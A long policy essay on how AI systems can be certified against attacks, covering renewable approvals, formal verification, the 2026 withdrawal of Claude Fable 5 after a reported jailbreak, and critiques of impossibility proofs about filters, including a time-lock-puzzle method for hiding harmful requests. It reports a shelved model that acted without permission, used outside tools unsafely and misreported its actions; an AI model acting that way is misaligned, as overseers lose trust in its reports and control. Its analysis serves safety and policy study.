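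For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays might expect to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. In the protocol, the manufacturer would promise to test the retrained version on 2,000 images kept out of the training data. It would release the update only if the program found at least 95% of collapsed lungs on the new scanner and did no worse than before on the old ones. If the update met both conditions, the manufacturer could release it without asking the FDA again. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention tumours.

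The FDA does not want manufacturers to use a plan to make whatever changes they like. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a draft in which the agency says a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The plan also becomes part of the device's authorisation. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final guidance for AI devices still covers the cases in which a change requires a new submission.

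Under a similar plan, the bank might get permission in advance to retrain its assistant's filter on new attacks, as long as the new filter blocks 95% of held-back variants and refuses no more than 1% of ordinary questions. But the bank doesn't know what the next attack will be, whereas the manufacturer knows which scanner is coming, and X-rays don't change to fool the program. A plan to retrain against whatever turns up comes close to the open-ended list that the FDA rejects. Changes that only narrow what the assistant can do, such as removing a permission or turning off a tool, would be easier to approve because an examiner can judge them without knowing the attack. They are also often the changes the bank needs to make first.

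### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a company's own pre-release testing stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but scrapped the release over concerns that its researchers raised during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was worse in two respects, Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It would also proceed without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

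OpenAI confirmed that its newest AI model, which it shelved, "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

These failures occurred without an attacker, but they would have mattered for security too. An attacker using prompt injection can exploit an agent's tendency to go beyond its instructions. If the agent also misreports its actions, anyone who relies on its reports to monitor it will be misled. OpenAI found both problems before the model reached ChatGPT users, which is what supporters of approval before release want.

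Still, OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and it made the decision. It could have gone ahead with the release, and no outside official would have had to explain why. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It shows that a company can stop its own release, but gives little idea of how often companies will do so when a rival is about to launch.

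### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, while ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Engineers write an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. They then prove that the program meets the specification. For a program P, a set of inputs X and a required property φ, this means proving that φ(P(x)) is true for every x in X. A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

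Formal proof of correctness is the strongest evidence a developer can present for approval before release, and some engineers see it as an alternative to endless patching. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, starts from the 423 security bugs that Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox in a single month with Claude Mythos and other AI models. Galois finds this frightening because attackers can use similar models and need only one good bug. Its solution, which it calls "the last patch you need", is for engineers to prove critical components correct before release.

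Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project of a few weeks in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned the expected outcome of each test into a property to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could not cover all of these inputs,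 because their number has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on RISC-V, a processor design, with a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Eight days later, Leip (2026) announced a proof for a complete program on x86, a much more common design that is harder to model, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Both projects verified the compiled program that the machine runs, so the compiler cannot introduce a mistake after the proof.

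A correct proof can still leave a system insecure. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof covers only its specification and model. They say that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A program that never crashes may still send a customer's balance to the wrong person.

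The need for a specification is also the main reason such proofs cover ordinary code and not a language model's response to arbitrary text. "Never read outside your own memory" has an exact meaning, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. The same paragraph about how a virus spreads might help a nurse or a terrorist. An AI that writes proofs faster would still need a definition of harm. An engineer could define harm as whatever a certain filter flags, but the proof would then inherit all the filter's mistakes.

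The way language models are made also makes them hard to certify. Programmers write ordinary software in parts with stated purposes, so engineers can prove properties of each part and combine the results. This is hard to do for a language model, which consists of billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to a design. Certified robustness methods give guarantees for small changes to a given input, but a jailbreak can be any text.

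Engineers can still prove properties of the code around a model. The bank could prove that its lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever text the model sends. The woman who posed as an auditor would then get nothing from the tool. The proof would not stop the assistant from giving her bad advice. It would also depend on the login system. If that system mixed up two customers, the tool would show one of them the other's account. If the bank rewrote the tool in April, it would have to prove the property again.

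## Approval that expires or can be withdrawn

When the bank rewrites its lookup tool, everyone involved knows that the old proof no longer applies. Supporters of renewable certification want it to be just as clear when any other evidence behind an approval stops applying. An examiner still tests the system before release and signs a certificate, but the certificate also lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the tools the system can use and the attacks testers knew about. Someone keeps checking those conditions, and the approval lapses when one of them fails.

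The hard part is deciding in advance which events should end an approval. If very few events do, the bank effectively has a one-time certificate with extra paperwork. But when nearly any change ends the approval, even rewording the system prompt, the bank's staff will learn to put off repairs.

### Evidence with an expiry date

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to confidential material, such as training records and the inner workings of models, to check leading developers' safety and security claims. They warn that an accurate conclusion "may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks", because developers change their software and users change their behaviour. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

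Auditors would look closely at governance and safety culture at regular intervals, since these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would monitor what can change overnight, such as a system's configuration. At the bank, this might mean a yearly review of who reads the alerts, a new assessment when the developer replaces the model, and a program that compares the assistant's permissions with the certified ones every hour. The program would detect a new permission within an hour, but it wouldn't detect that attackers had learned a technique the January testers didn't know.

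Readers of a certificate also need to know how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two not yet feasible. For now, an approval that lapses when something changes would therefore depend largely on the company reporting the change.

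An auditor paid by the company it certifies may lose that client if it lets the certificate lapse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

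Srivastava (2026) works out the record-keeping in more detail in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether a configured AI system may operate. Each piece of evidence records the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components it depends on. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. If the bank's developer replaced the model, the tests of whether the assistant refuses jailbreaks would lapse, but the proof about the lookup tool would remain valid because it doesn't depend on the model. If the bank replaced its login system, the proof would lapse and most of the jailbreak tests would remain valid.

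Srivastava connects this evidence to the harm a failure would do. For a given kind of failure F, a resulting harm H and the severity S of that harm, the expected loss L from one use of the system A is:

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets past the other controls and hurts somebody. Suppose the assistant requests the wrong account once in 1,000 sessions, a check in the tool misses one such request in 100, and each leak costs $500. The expected loss is half a cent per session, or $5,000 over a million sessions. If the evidence for the check expires, the bank can no longer assume that the check catches anything, and if it catches nothing, the expected loss over those million sessions is $500,000. The check may still be working perfectly, but someone should test it before anything else, and the bank might limit the tool until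 then.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework. His main example is an invented refund agent, and he lists seven hypotheses for others to test, so any expiry date chosen under the scheme is still a judgement. The lists of dependencies may also be hard to write. An engineer can say which parts of a database program rely on the login system, but a language model processes all its input as one stream of text, so a friendlier greeting in the system prompt could change how it responds to an attack. Evidence about the model's behaviour may therefore depend on almost all of that input, though the list for evidence about the controls around the model can be short.

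### When the product stays the same and the attackers improve

A certificate depends partly on things outside the system it covers. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues this about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Because no manufacturer can promise software without flaws, the Act requires manufacturers to run a process of assessing risks, handling flaws and shipping updates. But a manufacturer has to show conformity only when the product goes on the market and again if someone substantially modifies it.

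Mayoral-Vilches thinks this approach works only if finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a product's exploitable flaws can be known on the day it ships, attacks are rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discoveries. He argues that AI agents that hunt for flaws weaken the first assumption and invalidate the other three. A manufacturer facing a flood of reports can still comply by fixing the most dangerous flaws first and recording why. But it can do nothing about a robot lawnmower that passes every check on Monday and becomes easy to attack the following week because an agent, at around $100 an attempt, has found an old flaw. The mower hasn't changed, and a second assessment would be out of date just as quickly.

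He proposes making conformity continuous, with AI agents that defend the product for as long as it is in use. In his tests on a humanoid robot and a lawnmower, such an agent contained attacks that fully compromised the undefended machines. But he tested only two robots, and his employer, Alias Robotics, develops this kind of agent. The evidence about attackers is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. In an April 2024 experiment he cites, an agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. He answers that an agent that finds one real flaw in five tries can still overwhelm a human team if it is cheap and never stops. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month suggest that he is right about the trend.

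Mayoral-Vilches leaves aside AI systems as products, but his reasoning also applies to them. A new jailbreak technique can make the bank's assistant insecure even if neither the bank nor the developer has changed anything. A renewable certificate would have to include what attackers know among its conditions, and someone would have to keep attacking the assistant to check whether that condition still held. The examiner would then be doing the operator's work under the monitor-and-update model, and the main difference would be that an outsider could end the approval.

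### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already provides for certificates that expire and can be withdrawn, but only for some "high-risk" systems. The high-risk category includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 43 requires a provider to show before sale that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses the system itself and receives no such certificate. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside assessment. Their certificates last for at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the body can suspend or withdraw one early.

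The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count, much as under the FDA's change control plans. A new security filter that blocks more attacks arguably affects compliance by improving it, so a provider that reads the definition cautiously might delay an urgent patch.

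Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release, throughout its life, and must use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Under Article 73, the provider must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products already covered by other safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the latest text. The bank's assistant probably falls outside these rules because it looks up accounts and freezes cards but doesn't decide who gets credit. The model inside it may be subject to separate duties that began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable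 general-purpose models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents, but don't need anyone's approval to release them.

The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about repairs. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and distribute updates securely for a declared support period. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited a flaw, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours, with a final report on a 14-day deadline. Mayoral-Vilches points out that manufacturers generally need not report a flaw that nobody has exploited. He considers it a real question whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability under the Act, and leaves it open.

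The United States uses renewable approval in FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies authorise cloud services. Under its long-standing monitoring rules, a provider must scan its systems every month and give agencies an updated list of unfixed weaknesses. It has 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. An independent assessor tests a selection of the provider's controls every year, and a provider that falls behind can lose its authorisation. In 2025 the programme began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

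FedRAMP's deadlines are workable because a scanner can check a server's software against a public list of known flaws, most of which have an agreed severity score. Examiners of AI systems have no comparable list of jailbreaks. FedRAMP could require a bank's cloud provider to update an old operating system within 30 days, but before the same rule could be applied to an AI assistant, someone would have to decide that a prompt exposed a high-risk weakness.

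### Assessors inside the companies

Continuous checks require someone with continuous access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators keep inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

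OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Staff from three of the four organisations that now have deep access contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommended it.

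These arrangements address the weakness of the lower assurance levels, because an assessor inside the company may see a change that nobody would have reported. However, METR has no legal authority over Anthropic, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. If METR's staff found that a model's release was no longer justified, they could publish a report, but someone else would have to act on it.

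### The launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, three days after its launch. The model had no certificate, but it had gone through more testing than most certificates would require.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It added filters for hacking, biology and some other subjects to the version for general release, Fable 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own teams then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

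When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

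On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

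The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a specific company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even one of its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

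### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The next day, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that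 a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

In response to the complaint that they had singled out one company, officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

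Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that pulling models over such findings would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. A spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

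Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow technical point. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others in the field agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

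The two accounts of that Friday conflict less than they seem to. Officials wanted the model taken down while the problem was fixed, and Anthropic left it up because it thought there was hardly a problem. The two sides also had reasons to distrust each other. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

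### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let US organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

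The terms appear in a second letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately published other promises, including earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, computing power for government testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

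It had also trained the new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. It is unclear how much the filter influenced the decision. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but gave no measure of what had changed. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both to be extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own testers did not think the old safeguards had failed, and the promises may have influenced the decision at least as much as the filter did.

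### Withdrawal without an agreed threshold

Lutnick's terms resemble a renewable approval, since they set conditions and let the government withdraw permission if the conditions fail. But they include no test for determining beforehand whether a condition has failed. His letter of 26 June uses the phrase "should circumstances change", which could cover almost anything. Anthropic acknowledged this gap when it wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

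Amazon's finding would have scored 0 on the draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards because, according to Anthropic's own tests, it gave attackers nothing new. But officials had a reasonable argument for looking beyond the finding itself. If researchers got past the safeguards within days of launch, others might get further, and a minor bypass is some evidence that a serious one exists. Assessors could have raised the score for that reason, but the scale doesn't require them to.

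Whether to switch a model off while a reported jailbreak is investigated depends partly on how likely the jailbreak is to be serious. Let s be that probability, H the harm per day, in dollars, that a serious jailbreak would do, and C the daily cost of switching the model off. Switching it off makes sense if s × H > C. With H at $1 billion and C at $20 million, the model should go off if the probability is above 2%. Anthropic thought the probability was close to zero because weaker models could do the same things, and officials evidently thought it was higher, so both could have followed the same rule and reached opposite decisions.

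The rule also shows the value of a smaller response. If a filter that blocks only the reported behaviour stops the harm and costs $1 million a day in lost business, it is worth switching on even if the chance of harm is only 0.1%. The government's order did not allow this option, and in practice it shut both models down completely.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process to avoid another such emergency. CAISI and the National Security Agency would collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request the attack unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain the method. The response would range from a patch to identity checks to cutting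 off public access. If this process had existed in June, officials could have learned whether other models gave the same answers before they ordered anything. The proposal doesn't set the score at which a model must be withdrawn.

Leaving that decision to developers would bring back the problem of companies judging their own products. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that when outside testers report jailbreaks, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Sacks complained of much the same thing.

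Government discretion has drawbacks too. Kessler confirmed that the June letter had gone through no interagency review and said none was required. Six days after the order, a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department for its legal authority, the factual basis for its finding of unacceptable risk, and an explanation of its technical evaluation. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on releases but doubted that more regulation meant more security. He said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary testing framework.

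OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". If so, it is an unusual one, because developers cannot read the conditions beforehand or know what evidence would satisfy them, and a rival's report may be enough to start the process. Fear of losing a product gives developers a reason to be careful, but it may also discourage them from publicising weaknesses that they find themselves.

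If the bank's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday night through no fault of the bank's. The obvious remedy would have been to switch to another model, but the bank's certificate would have covered the assistant only with Fable 5. An approval that can end overnight is much easier to manage if the examiner has also tested a fallback, perhaps a weaker model with the lookup tool turned off.

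To write a usable threshold, an examiner would have to settle several questions that divide supporters of the three positions. One is whether the mathematical proofs about fixed safeguards mean that every certificate is false from the start or only that it should expire soon. Another is whether anyone can measure the effort an attack takes well enough to put a figure in a certificate, for example by withdrawing approval once a universal jailbreak takes less than 100 hours to find. Even a reliable figure would be of little use if that much effort didn't deter attackers with enough money or anger. Renewing an approval after a repair makes sense only if the repair has made the next attack harder, which depends on whether patching works on AI systems at all.

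## What has been proved about fixed safeguards and one-time tests

Vassilev's theorems, which NIST announced in June 2026, concern which statements a computer can prove. They don't establish that a jailbreak exists, although NIST told the public that some prompt can get past any AI system's safeguards, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim for a trade audience. If that claim is right, a certificate stating that a system resists every jailbreak is false from the start, however good the tests were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives a better reason to distrust one-time certification: an attacker can wait until the tests are over.

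### Vassilev's theorems

Vassilev starts with a policy, Π, an organisation's rules about which prompts its system should refuse. He writes Γ for the set of prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker, C, is a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof of it, and returns 1 only if T is true and the checker can verify the proof. He uses "checker" for every kind of safeguard, including filters, access rules and monitoring. At first he assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited.

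His Proposition 1 is that Γ is infinite. If Γ were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. Someone could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of that prompt and tell the system to ignore that sentence. The system would then process the original request, so the new prompt would also belong in Γ. But the new prompt is longer than the longest prompt in Γ, which is a contradiction.

Theorem 2 is that for any checker there is a true statement it cannot confirm, whatever proof anyone offers. Vassilev follows a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The statement T is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a number of bits, which means that x has no short description. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program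 about as long as the text.

Such statements are often true. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, all but finitely many of its prompts require a longer program.

Vassilev uses a search program to show that the checker cannot confirm this. The program goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. If C ever accepts a proof that some x has no program of n bits or less, the search program prints x and stops. The search program is short because n is the only part of it that grows, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 5,000 bits, the whole program is about 5,020 bits long. If it ever printed x, x would have a program of 5,020 bits, although C had just accepted a proof that x needs more than a million. So a reliable checker never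 accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

Real models have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Theorem 3 is meant to cover these models. Vassilev considers two cases. In case (5), every prompt in Γ has a program of n bits or less that produces it. In case (6), at least one prompt has no program that short, and he repeats the argument of Theorem 2. He concludes from the two theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

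### From unprovable statements to jailbreaks

The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. Before the proof, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of T, that x is an adversarial prompt unacceptable under the policy, but he never proves that a checker fails on a statement of that kind. A filter can block x without anyone knowing the shortest program that prints x. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will block a long, random-looking prompt with that word in it.

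Theorem 2 cannot imply that every system has a jailbreak, because it also holds for a filter that blocks every prompt. Such a filter is a finite safeguard with a single rule. Γ is then the set of all prompts, which is infinite, so the theorem applies. Infinitely many prompts have no short program, and no checker can confirm this for any of them once n is large enough.

Such a filter fails Vassilev's definition of alignment, which requires processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking undesirable ones. He could fairly object that nobody would deploy it, but his proofs never use the requirement to process acceptable prompts, so that requirement can't supply the missing step. Some useful systems also can't produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the prompt. Suppose the bank's assistant could only choose among 200 replies written by the bank's staff. A customer might trick it into giving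 the wrong reply, but no prompt would get instructions for a weapon out of it. Theorem 2 would apply to this assistant just as it does to any other.

The definition of Γ causes a related problem. A jailbreak is a prompt that the policy should block but doesn't, so if Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, it contains no jailbreaks. Proposition 1 can also fail on this reading. If a bank blocks only an exact list of 1,000 prompts, Γ is finite, and adding the sentence about the weather to a listed prompt produces one that is not on the list.

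Alternatively, Γ might contain every prompt that people would consider harmful, whether or not the policy blocks it. Proposition 1 is then plausible. But Vassilev's search program has to go through the prompts in Γ in order of length, so it needs a way to tell which prompts are harmful. Anyone who could write that part of the program would already have the perfect filter that the theorem is supposed to rule out. Theorem 2 still holds, because the program can instead search all possible strings, regardless of whether they are harmful, much as in Chaitin's argument.

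Theorem 3 has a further gap. Under the theorem, there is a true statement that the checker cannot confirm, but in case (5), as Vassilev says himself, T "does not hold". He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm T, although a checker that doesn't confirm a false statement is working properly.

Case (5) is also easy to reach. A program can print any prompt by containing its text, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself. A context window of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters a token, holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits a character. The argument in case (6) works only if n is larger than the search program, which includes the checker. If the checker is a small piece of software, n can meet this condition and still be far below 32 million bits. If the checker is a language model with 10 billion parameters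 of 16 bits each, the search program is at least 160 billion bits long, and n must be larger still. Every prompt that fits in the window then has a program shorter than n, so case (6) never arises.

Vassilev has two stronger arguments that don't rely on Gödel's theorems. One is that nobody can test every prompt, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens can receive 10^5,000,000 different prompts. This is a good reason to treat a certificate as evidence rather than a guarantee. But it doesn't show that any prompt can still defeat the safeguards, because one rule can cover an unlimited number of prompts.

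His other argument is that language is ambiguous. His example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. A filter given only this sentence must treat all three alike, so it will either block the historian's request or allow the thief's. More rules won't remove the conflict, although the filter might do better with information about who is asking. The argument shows that a useful text filter will make some mistakes, but not how serious they will be.

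The conclusion that NIST announced may still be true of the systems people use today. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. The theoretical work that Microsoft's red team relied on is also more relevant, because it concerns a model's chance of producing a given output. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof after peer review. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of it, so Vassilev has had no occasion to answer objections like these.

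### A patched system is also finite

If the theorem did prove that every finite set of safeguards has a hole, the bank's assistant would still have one after any number of patches, because each patch replaces one finite set of safeguards with another. Vassilev seems aware of this, since he explains in NIST's announcement that mathematicians can add statements to a theory to deal with the contradictions they find, "but you're back to where you started".

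So the theorem would apply equally to a certified system and a patched one. If patching is better, it must be because holes stay open for less time or new ones are harder to find, and the theorem addresses neither. Vassilev is reassured that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a hole, but the proof would hold whether the search took ten seconds or ten years. Only experiments can show whether a patch makes the search longer.

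*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes the parallel problem for systems that modify themselves. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If a developer tries to escape this limit by letting the system change, someone has to verify that each change preserves safety, and the same obstacle returns "one level up". The paper deals with hypothetical systems with unbounded abilities, so the bank needn't worry much about it. But its logic applies to anyone who hopes to prove a system safe by patching it often enough.

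### What stronger assumptions can prove about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a conclusion about filters that does follow from their assumptions. They require a filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They also assume the filter runs much faster than the model it protects. This is realistic, since a company that could run an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model.

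Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that a sender can create quickly but a recipient can open only after a set amount of computation. If a puzzle hiding a harmful request takes ten seconds to open, a model that spends ten seconds on it will find the request, but a filter that has a tenth of a second cannot detect that the puzzle contains one.

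The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. A greater weakness is that it proves only that some models have this flaw. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial at first. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by using a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. The theft shows that such flaws can cause real harm, but one case does not establish how often they do.

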